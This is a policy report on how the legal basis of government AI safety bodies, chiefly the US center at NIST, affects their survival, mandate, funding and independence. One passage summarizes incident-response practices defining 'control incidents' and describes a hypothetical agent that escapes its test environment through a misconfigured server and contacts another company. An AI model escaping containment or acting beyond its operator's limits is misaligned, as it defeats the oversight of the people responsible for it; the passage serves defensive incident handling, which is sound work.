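# Statute or Executive Decision: How the Legal Basis of Government AI Safety Bodies Affects Their Durability

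## What legal bases can an AI safety body have, and what does it mean for one to last?

An AI safety body is a government unit that evaluates, sets standards for or supervises advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, the European Union, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. Most are small technical teams inside a larger ministry or agency. A developer typically gives the team access to a model, sometimes before release, and the team tests whether it could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or produce a biological weapon.

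Some government AI safety bodies exist because a minister or president decided to create them, and others because a legislature passed a law. There have already been changes under both arrangements, although one would expect a law to provide more stability. The US institute, which rests on a departmental decision, has had three names in three years. The law behind the Korean institute had already been amended by two acts before it took effect.

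A body's legal basis is the legal act or power under which it exists and works. It determines who can close or redirect the body and what they have to do first.

### From an announcement to an independent agency

The least formal basis is an announcement. A minister declares that a new institute exists and gives it staff and money that the department already has. Britain's institute began this way. The same minister, or the next one, can merge, rename or close it by another announcement, without a legislative vote. The main obstacles are the staff's employment contracts and the embarrassment the change would cause.

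The US body belongs here too, although its work still needs a basis in statute. The Commerce Department founded it under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that works on measurement and standards. Under President Trump the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This report calls it "the US center" under all three names. As the congressional analyst Saturno (2023) points out in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, an American agency may perform only functions for which it has statutory authority in some form. A department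 that sets up a new unit must therefore find authority for the unit's work in the laws that already govern the department. Closing the unit does not change those laws, so a later secretary could start it again.

A more formal basis is an executive order (a president's written directive to the executive branch) or a formal ministerial decision. The text cites a legal power, and officials have to follow it until somebody replaces it, which makes it harder to neglect quietly. But nobody outside the executive has a say in whether it is revoked. A new president can revoke an order by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and the European Commission can repeal one of its own decisions by adopting a new one.

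Legislators can also name a body in a spending law. In the United States such laws pass both houses and go to the president like any others, and Saturno notes that they have the same legal force. But the money usually lasts a year, and Congress can drop the body by leaving the line out of the next act. An executive order ranks below a spending act but can outlast it, because the order stands until someone revokes it. Only the language of the act itself is law, so a favorable mention in an accompanying committee report gives a body political encouragement but no legal footing.

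Then come statutes made to last, and with them the difference between "may" and "shall". A statute that permits a body settles that the government can lawfully have one, and it often lists the body's functions. The minister can still decline to set it up, or close it later, without asking the legislature. South Korea's AI Framework Act, also translated as the AI Basic Act, is a case where a good deal hangs on the verb, and where accounts of the law differ:

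- CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, carries an introduction according to which the law "establishes" a safety institute.
- In the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the act "called for" the science minister to establish, designate or operate a set of bodies that includes the institute.
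- The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary published in Vietnam, has the minister "may establish" the institute and the government "may provide" its funding.

The Vietnamese summary covers the provision function by function, which is a reason to prefer it on this point. If it is correct, the minister could close the Korean institute without breaking the act.

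If a statute provides that a minister *shall* establish a body, closing it is unlawful until the legislature amends or repeals the statute. If a minister closes it anyway, only someone with the right to sue can challenge the closure in court. Such a law can still end without a repeal if it contains a sunset clause, under which it expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

The strongest form is a separate legal person with protected leadership. The body can own property, sign contracts and employ people in its own name, and the government can remove its head only for stated reasons such as misconduct. The governors of the US Federal Reserve have this kind of protection by statute, although how far Congress may restrict a president's power to dismiss officials is a constitutional question. A government needs the legislature to abolish such a body, and without new legislation it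 can replace the leadership only when terms expire or when it can show cause for dismissal. None of the AI safety bodies compared here takes this form. The Japanese and Korean institutes come closest, because each is part of a host organisation that is a separate legal person, though neither institute is one itself.

Few bodies sit at one point on this range. Most US agencies work under a patchwork of statutes, as Saturno observes, and the EU's AI Office rests on both a Commission decision that created it and a regulation that gives the Commission tasks. How hard it is to undo any of these arrangements depends on which part someone wants to undo and whose signature or vote that takes.

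### What counts as lasting

Durability here means how far a body keeps four things when the government changes.

| What the body keeps | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Existence | The body, or a recognizable successor under another name, still operates |
| Mandate | It still has the tasks it was told or permitted to carry out |
| Capacity | It still has the money and staff to do them |
| Independence | It can reach and publish findings that the government dislikes |

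Suppose a country founds a Model Testing Office with 80 staff to look for dangerous capabilities in new AI systems and publish what it finds. After an election, a new minister keeps the office but tells it to concentrate on helping domestic firms win export orders. She lets its budget fall until 25 people remain and asks to approve every report before release. The office would still be counted as a surviving agency, with a website and a director, even though it has lost its original mandate, much of its capacity and its independence.

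A statute would have protected the office only if its wording was specific enough. A bare duty to maintain a Model Testing Office would have stopped none of the minister's three moves. A list of required functions would have blocked the switch to export promotion, or at least forced her to keep some testing alongside it. To protect the reports, the law would have needed to require publication or make the director difficult for her to dismiss. The budget would have been harder still to protect, because in most systems the legislature sets funding separately, often every year.

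Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one. In May 2026 the US center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI plan, and that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The center had plainly survived the change of president and kept a fair amount of its working capacity. Its mandate had changed with the secretary's wishes, as one would expect of a body that rests on a department's decision. The renegotiation is weak evidence about the center's independence, since it doesn't show that anyone altered a finding.

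A statutory mandate can also limit what a body does. The functions listed in the Vietnamese summary of the Korean act are mostly research, standards work and international cooperation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, urges the legislature to amend Article 12 so that the institute may evaluate AI systems already in use and publish the results. If ITIF is right that this requires an amendment, a body based on a minister's decision has an advantage, because the minister could add the task with a memo, though the minister could remove a task just as easily.

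A body created by statute does not necessarily hold the powers the statute creates. Under the Korean act, the science ministry can inspect companies, compel them to hand over data and order them to correct violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Fines reach 30 million won, about $21,000. The institute could keep everything the act gives it and still depend on the ministry, or on a company's voluntary cooperation, for access to a model.

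### Authorization and appropriation

US law separates the authority to run a program from the money to run it, and many proposals to protect the US center depend on that difference. An authorization is a law that sets up or continues an agency or program and defines what it may do. It may also suggest a funding level. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency spend from the Treasury, usually for one year. The Constitution requires an appropriation before any money leaves the Treasury, but it does not require an authorization first. Saturno traces the authorization requirement to House rules dating from 1837 and Senate rules dating from 1850.

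If a law authorizes $50 million a year for a testing center, the center gets none of that money until Congress appropriates it. Congress may appropriate $50 million, $10 million, or nothing, even if the law authorizes "not less than" a certain sum.

Congress can also appropriate money for a program that no earlier law authorized. The appropriation then "in effect, carries its own authorization", according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, and the program may spend the money. But while the bill is on the House floor, any member can object that an item lacks authorization, and if the chair agrees, the item is removed. An executive order does not answer the objection unless the item's defenders can trace the order to a statute. A body that exists only by presidential order is therefore more exposed than a unit inside an agency with a broad organic statute (the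 law that establishes an agency and states its functions), because a general grant of authority can be enough. The Senate's version of the rule behind these objections is narrower, and the House can waive its own, so a missing authorization is a greater risk for a body without support in the majority.

Losing funding also affects statutory and executive bodies differently. When Congress gives an agency too little money for a duty that a statute imposes, the duty remains in force, and courts do not treat the shortfall as an implied repeal. The agency generally cannot make up the gap from funds meant for other purposes, and Congress can also forbid it to spend anything on the task. A statutory body without money therefore still exists in law, with unmet obligations, and a later Congress can revive it by funding it. When the money for a body created by executive decision stops, the next government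 has no statutory duty to cite and has to make the case for the body again.

### Why statutes are easier to change in some countries

How well a statute protects an AI safety body depends on how hard it is to pass a new law. A US president cannot repeal a statute alone, because repeal takes a majority in the House and, for most bills, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Even a president whose party controls both chambers may fall short. The president can also veto a repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. The same requirements make it hard to establish a body by statute.

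In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government normally holds a majority in the lower house and controls most of its timetable. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. A British government that wanted to abolish a statutory AI institute could therefore expect to succeed. It would have to publish a bill, defend it in debate and put its members' votes on record, which may deter a government that cares only a little about the matter but will not stop a determined one. A minority government would also need votes from other parties.

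South Korea has a president, but its executive can submit bills directly to the legislature, and the two can move fast when they agree. The National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, to take effect on 22 January 2026. The consolidated text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists amending acts of 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026, the second only two days before the law took effect. DigitalToday reported that the science minister called those last revisions proof that government and parliament had worked together. A statutory basis is therefore a weaker guarantee of durability in Seoul or London, when government and legislature are aligned, than it is in Washington.

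### The bodies compared

| Jurisdiction and body | Year | Creating act | Host | Power to compel companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: the US center, founded as the AI Safety Institute | Announced 2023 | Commerce Department decision | NIST | No; tests by agreement |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Government announcement | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No; tests by agreement |
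| European Union: AI Office | 2024 | Commission decision; tasks under the EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, through the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministerial decision | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government decision; permissive statute in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No; the science ministry has such powers |
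| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No |

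## How was the US center created, and what happened to it when the government changed?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), does not name the institute, so the closeness of the dates does not show that the order created it.

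Biden's order gave NIST work to do but left open how NIST should organize it. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also called for testing environments and for guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Section 4.2 required the secretary to make companies report on their work on the most powerful models, including red-team results.

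When Biden wanted a new body, he called for it in his executive order. Section 12 set up a White House AI Council with the words "There is established". Section 4.3 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee on critical infrastructure whose name may add to the confusion about the institute.

President Biden supported the institute politically, but the Commerce Department made the decision to set it up. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November. According to the department's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would "support the responsibilities" that Biden had just assigned to the department.

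The Commerce Department's own releases leave the institute's founding date unclear. In November 2023 officials wrote that Commerce "will establish" it. When Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* put the founding in the future tense in its first sentence and in the past tense two sentences later. A year after Biden's order, the department said it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute. FedScoop dates the founding to 2024, alongside that of a NIST consortium of companies and universities. An act of Congress would have had an enactment date and probably a list of functions.

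### Why revoking the order did not close the institute

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, according to his message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation removed the legal basis for anything that existed only because of the order, including the White House AI Council, which depended entirely on section 12. The institute kept its legal basis because a Commerce Secretary had set it up inside an agency that gets its powers from statutes. Closing it would have required a separate decision by the new secretary, Howard Lutnick, which he did not make.

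The revocation ended the duties that the department had founded the institute to help carry out. Three days later, Trump signed another order that, according to NIST's summary, directed a review of actions under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy. The institute was an obvious candidate for that review.

Revoking the order left one presidential instruction in force. This was a separate national security memorandum in which Biden had made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety testing. But the memorandum was subject to a review of all of Biden's national security memorandums, due by 6 March 2025, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

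In February 2025 it was unclear whether the institute would last. Fortune (2025) covered reports of coming staff cuts, which neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had confirmed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive. A week later, unnamed sources told Axios that technical staff, which would include the institute's employees, seemed safe for the moment. They also said that the institute was still working on the national security risks of the most advanced models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

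No law prevented Lutnick from closing the institute during these months. He could have done so with a press release like the one that announced it, so its survival is evidence about what the new administration wanted, not evidence that the institute's legal basis was strong.

### What the 2025 renaming changed

Lutnick settled the question on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stay within NIST. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and gave the center a new list of tasks. Next to the tasks in the founding announcement, the list looks like this:

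| Area | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; provide testing environments for researchers | Lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; authentication of AI-generated content | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
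| Foreign AI systems | Not mentioned | Assess adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work with other countries | Align with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |

The center kept much of the institute's work. It tests advanced models by voluntary agreement with their developers and concentrates on severe risks. Lutnick also kept the role set out in Biden's memorandum. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the center would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the center into law, said in January 2026 that the body had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, MeriTalk reported.

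The center lost some tasks, including its work on authenticating AI-generated content. Its international role almost reversed, from aligning with other governments' institutes to opposing those governments' regulations. A House Science Committee hearing charter (2026) says the secretary restructured the institute "and its responsibilities." Congress did not vote on the change, which required no amendment to any earlier law.

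The consortium went through a similar change in May 2026. NIST dropped "Safety" from its name and gave it a new scope, which followed a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan. But FedScoop's list of its six new working groups still includes one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security. Both bodies seem to have kept at least some of their safety work after the word was removed from their names.

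At the January hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported making the center permanent. He also said the most important thing was for it to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. He did not say the center should stop evaluating models, but his emphasis was a sign of a larger change, because an official who mainly wants standards from the center has less reason to defend its testing.

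### A lost director and a rival testing process

The more serious losses came in the administration's second year. In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the center and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. No statute protected him from dismissal. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent director since. The head of NIST, whom NIST identified in August as Arvind Raman, is also the center's acting director, so the center has only part of his attention.

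This happened just as officials were becoming more interested in testing. In April the AI developer Anthropic said it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that alarm over such models led the White House to reverse course and support some safety measures. In May the center signed its new testing agreements with three developers.

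On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a process for the government to access powerful models before their release. Agencies had 60 days to set criteria for which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then use the criteria to identify such models, and the government asks for up to 30 days of access before release, according to CIO Dive. Companies may refuse, and a clause in the order rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

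Accounts of the order differ on who does the testing:

- In a letter about the center, Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, quotes the order as directing three officials to develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. They are the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
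- Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) puts NIST among the agencies that have to establish the process, and has the NSA making the formal determinations afterwards.
- The American National Standards Institute, in ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), describes NIST as one of the agencies that the others must consult.

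The accounts are compatible if the three agencies run the process and NIST advises them. Budd's account deserves the most weight because he quotes the order directly. On that reading, the center has at most an advisory role in the government's main new testing program, and only through NIST. The order didn't take any tasks away from the center, and the center's own agreements with developers remained in place. But developers now had another part of the government to deal with on cyber testing, one that had access to classified information and was acting on a direct presidential instruction.

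### The halt in published evaluations

A week later, on 9 June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the center. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded on 26 June with his letter to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. He cited reports that the center had received instructions to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible". The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had raised the issue more than a month earlier.

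The letter is a friendly request. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed with the administration's aim of protecting critical infrastructure. He argued for publication on practical grounds, saying that outside researchers can build on published tests and American businesses can learn which foreign models to avoid. He could not cite a law that the halt had broken. Lutnick's list instructs the center to conduct evaluations but does not mention publishing them, so officials could stop publication without amending the list.

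The motive for the halt is uncertain. Officials may have wanted secrecy for security reasons, since a detailed account of how well a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, and the June order had just made the government's cyber benchmarking classified. Or they may have wanted to control what the public learns about American companies' products. The two evaluations that Budd cites don't settle the matter. Both dealt with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the one from September 2025 reported "shortcomings and risks", which the administration could welcome. Hiding embarrassing results about American products wouldn't require stopping reports like these, so if the halt covers them too, the security motive is somewhat more plausible, though the other remains possible.

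The center may still be testing models, but under either explanation the public can't see the results or check whether the center would report something that the government or a developer disliked.

Some work continued despite the halt. On 16 October 2026 the center, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with incidents while developers train or evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Judging by a summary in the National Law Review, the document is substantial and technical. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's actions count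 as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

Suppose an agent in a training run finds a misconfigured server, escapes its test environment and messages another company. Under the practices, the developer should shut down the run, pause similar agents and preserve the logs and the model. Before restarting, it should check that the new controls would have caught the escape, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should notify the other company and make any report the law requires. Then it should voluntarily share what it learned with the center and the NSA.

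The document is good evidence that the center still has capable staff and that other agencies want to work with it. It also adds the center to the list of bodies to which developers should report control incidents. But it offers general guidance for companies and does not evaluate any named company's model. Such guidance is close to the standards work Kratsios asked for in January, and the publications that stopped appearing were evaluations, not guidance.

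### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported that officials at the center "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. The story doesn't identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The claim is plausible and fits the earlier report in the *Journal*, but no published document confirms it. It is unclear whether "reporting" means sending the White House regular updates or getting its approval for decisions.

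The legal effect would be small in either case. The center would still formally belong to NIST, and the president already directs the Commerce Department, so White House staff have always been able to get what they want from the center through the secretary. An informal arrangement makes this quicker and leaves less of a record. Under a normal chain of command, an official who wanted to change a finding would have to go through the secretary and the director of NIST, either of whom might object or record the request.

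Critics told the Associated Press they feared that decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons would be political, and that findings would be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The story doesn't report that anyone has altered a finding.

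Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The story names no one who holds this view, but the view has some merit. The center has about $10 million a year and no permanent director, so it needs a powerful backer, and OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give it more funding and support. However, a backer in the White House can also withdraw support, and might expect a say in what the center publishes.

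In its statement to the Associated Press, the White House pointed to other initiatives, saying that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. The AP did not report how either would relate to the center. If the force takes up questions about dangerous models, the center could become its technical staff or gain another competitor.

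### The "super intelligence" order as a test

In autumn 2026 Trump changed the executive branch's term for AI to "super intelligence", which allows a direct comparison of what a president can and can't change alone. He proposed the name in a speech at the United Nations and put it to his followers on social media, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored it over "superior intelligence". He signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the idea went from speech to policy in a week.

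The order tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other "non-statutory documents". Agencies complied quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a nine-year-old topic page, used the new term by the next day. By the time of the October practices, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its partner at the NSA was the Super Intelligence Security Center.

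The legal definition of artificial intelligence did not change. Title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401(3), defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Congress enacted this definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database CounselStack. Biden used the definition in his 2023 order, and Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning, although the two presidents have opposing AI policies.

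The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change the statutory definition. Trump's order therefore gives Kratsios 60 days, until late November 2026, to draft a definition that the president could propose to Congress. Until Congress acts, every law that uses the current definition keeps its scope, whatever agencies call the technology on their websites.

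The president got the change within days in documents under his control, but he has to ask Congress to make the same change in the statute. If Congress had established the center by name, its legal name would also have survived the order, although NIST might have used the new term in press releases.

The renaming is only a mild test, though, because Trump did not try to override the statute and the center's name matters little. It can't show how well a statute would protect more important work, such as publishing results, from an administration determined to stop it.

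### How the center scores on durability

The four parts of durability look different at two dates. The first is May 2026, after the new testing agreements and before the June order.

| Part | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Kept | Kept |
| Mandate | Mostly kept, with a narrower focus on national security | Unchanged on paper; other agencies lead classified cyber testing |
| Capacity | Working, but with unstable leadership | Weakened; still able to produce technical guidance |
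| Independence | Largely untested | Poor |

The center still exists, and it has kept its host, its agreements with developers and much of its work under three names. Its mandate, the list of tasks from June 2025, still applies as far as anyone has reported. It is unclear how much of the most important testing will go through the center now that the NSA, CISA and the Treasury have their own process.

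The center's capacity is harder to judge from outside. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no number, and a leadership vacancy can do more damage than a small staff cut if companies no longer know who can make commitments. Still, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and it had enough staff to produce the October practices.

The low score for independence is mainly due to the halt in publication, which both Budd and the Associated Press treat as serious. The reported link to the White House adds to the concern but is less certain. The score for May is not high either, because in the cases reported here the center had not published a finding that its own government disliked, and nobody knew whether it could.

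Most of the damage came more than a year after the change of president, under the administration that had decided to keep the center. As with the invented Model Testing Office, a law that only required the government to keep the center would have made little difference. A law that also required it to publish evaluations, except for classified material, would have been useful in June 2026, because officials would have had to justify withholding each report or ask Congress to change the law.

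## What does NIST's founding law allow the center to do, and what does it rule out?

Congress has never passed a law establishing the center, so it works under the laws that govern its host, NIST. When the center tests a model or signs an agreement with a developer, it uses a power that Congress gave to the Commerce Secretary or to NIST's director. It can do only what NIST can do, and only as far as those two officials allow.

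### The laws the center borrows

NIST's organic statute dates from 1901, and Congress rewrote it in 1988. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), opens with "There is established within the Department of Commerce", so abolishing NIST itself would take another act of Congress. The statute authorizes the secretary, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" for its purposes. Four of the functions it lists matter most for AI:

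- making contracts, including research agreements with companies
- developing methods for testing equipment and systems
- working with industry and other governments on voluntary standards
- advising government and industry on technical problems

A longer list of optional activities follows, including studying computer systems and publishing technical data that matter to the public and nobody else provides. The last item lets the director add "similar" activities.

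Neither list mentions AI. Congress dealt with AI separately in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which added section 278h-1 to title 15 of the U.S. Code. The act was part of that year's defense bill. Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto. The override is only weak evidence of support for the AI provisions, because they were a small part of a bill that Congress passes every year.

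Section 278h-1 is about "trustworthy" AI, which in this law covers safety and security as well as fairness and transparency. It lets NIST's director support research on auditing, benchmarks, how well AI systems withstand attacks, and any other area the director considers critical. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act added the power to set up testbeds, including ones that examine what could make an AI system fail or expose it to attack.

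The testbed clause covers systems that malfunction or come under attack, but the center also tests whether a model that works as designed would help someone build a weapon. The director's power to name other critical areas probably covers that testing too. Even if it doesn't, nobody has much reason to challenge the testing in court, since a company that objects to a test can decline to take part.

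Another clause lets NIST support "one or more institutes", meaning research institutes that universities and other organizations run with federal grants. It therefore doesn't provide a legal basis for the original AI Safety Institute, despite the similar name.

Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code also lets the center work with companies, through cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and outside partners. The laboratory contributes staff, facilities or other resources but no money, while the partner contributes its own resources and may pay. NIST qualifies as a federal laboratory because a substantial part of its work is research by federal employees. A White House policy office probably would not qualify, so the center could lose this power if a president moved it there.

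These agreements can have many parties, so they suit a group like the NIST consortium. The consortium lets NIST draw on its members' expertise without testing their products. Its task group on monitoring and containing AI agents commented on the October incident practices, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### No power to compel

None of these laws lets NIST demand a model, block a release or fine anyone. The research and advisory work that Congress listed includes nothing like an order backed by a penalty. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply for national defense, to require developers to report on their most powerful models.

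The law contains few explicit prohibitions, and they are narrow. NIST may not use its AI risk framework to require particular technology products, and a similar ban applies to its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Government agencies also may not regulate companies using information the companies provided for that infrastructure work. This last ban does not mention AI evaluations, so a regulator with its own powers could in principle act on the center's findings. Representative Obernolte has called the center's evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", MeriTalk reported.

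### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and plans to release it in two months. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May 2026 agreements, the agency does not name the legal power it used. Section 3710a would do, and so would NIST's general power to make contracts. Under section 3710a, an evaluation would go like this:

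1. The center and the developer negotiate an agreement. The Commerce Secretary can reserve 30 days to reject it or require changes, and has to explain either decision in writing. The developer can refuse to sign, and no penalty follows.
2. The developer provides the model. Section 3710a lets a laboratory accept a partner's property and services. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can hide what it is capable of. The developer can still hold back, or offer only the public version. That might break a promise in the agreement, but the statute sets no fine for it.
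3. The center runs its tests, under NIST's function of developing test methods and the director's powers over AI safety research and testbeds. Experts from other agencies may join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access.
4. The center tells the developer what it found, using NIST's power to advise industry. The developer can fix the problems or ignore them. NIST's announcement speaks of "voluntary product improvements".
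5. The developer releases the model when it likes. NIST has no authority at this step, even if the tests went badly.
6. The center may publish its findings under NIST's organic statute. It may not disclose the developer's trade secrets or confidential business information, and the director can keep results of the same sensitive kind private for up to five years. Section 3710a gives the developer no veto over the rest, although the agreement might.

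The government can also decide not to publish at the last step, and these laws do not require it to give a reason. When officials reportedly stopped the center's publications in June 2026, they chose not to use a power that Congress had left optional.

Developers have reason to agree to this because they get free testing by people who can draw on classified knowledge, keep their trade secrets, and face no punishment from the center for a bad result. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing helps the company "stay ahead of risks" such as AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated both. With the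 three that signed in May, five major American developers now have agreements.

That is a good record for a voluntary system, but it doesn't show what would happen in a hard case. A developer that expected an embarrassing result, or was rushing to beat a competitor, could skip the test for that model.

The center needs no agreement to test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can download and run such a model. This is how the center could test DeepSeek's models. The center therefore depends most on the voluntary cooperation of American companies with closed models, above all before release.

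### What Congress requires and what it only permits

NIST's public list, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, distinguishes between congressional and presidential orders. The difference between "shall" and "may" within the congressional orders matters just as much for the center's future.

| Required of NIST | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI | Support research on AI safety, security and robustness |
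| Develop a voluntary AI risk framework and update it periodically | Support work on auditing methods and benchmarks |
| Support standards for trustworthy AI and for detecting bias | Set up testbeds that look for vulnerabilities |
| Take part in developing AI standards | Make testing agreements with companies |
| Write guidance on sharing and documenting data (due by January 2022) | Publish technical findings |

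If a secretary closed the center, NIST would still have to do everything in the left column. Other staff could do the work, as they did when NIST published the AI risk framework in January 2023, ten months before the institute was announced. NIST could stop everything in the right column without violating section 278h-1. That column covers most of what the center is known for, including its evaluations of unreleased models.

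There is only a weak argument that a 2022 law turned the permissions in the 2020 act into duties. Under the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence*, a section of title 42, the director "shall continue to support" the development of AI and carry out the activities of the 2020 act. But Congress left the word "may" in the 2020 act and used it again when it added testbeds in the 2022 law. A summary on the website PolicyRisk lists more staff and laboratories, standards for safer AI, and cybersecurity tools among the things the duty includes, but does not mention testing companies' models before release.

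The required tasks do restrict what an administration can change. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has told NIST to revise the AI risk framework, and that Kratsios welcomed this direction at the January hearing. The AI Action Plan calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change. NIST can lawfully make those cuts because Congress did not require the framework to cover those topics. But it can't lawfully drop fairness and bias, which Congress put on a list of terms the framework must define. No comparable requirement protects the center's tests for cyber or biological risks.

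The duties have no end date, but Congress suggested funding levels for them only through 2025. Section 278h-1 authorized $64 million for 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025. Those sums were for all of NIST's work under the section, so they aren't directly comparable to the center's roughly $10 million.

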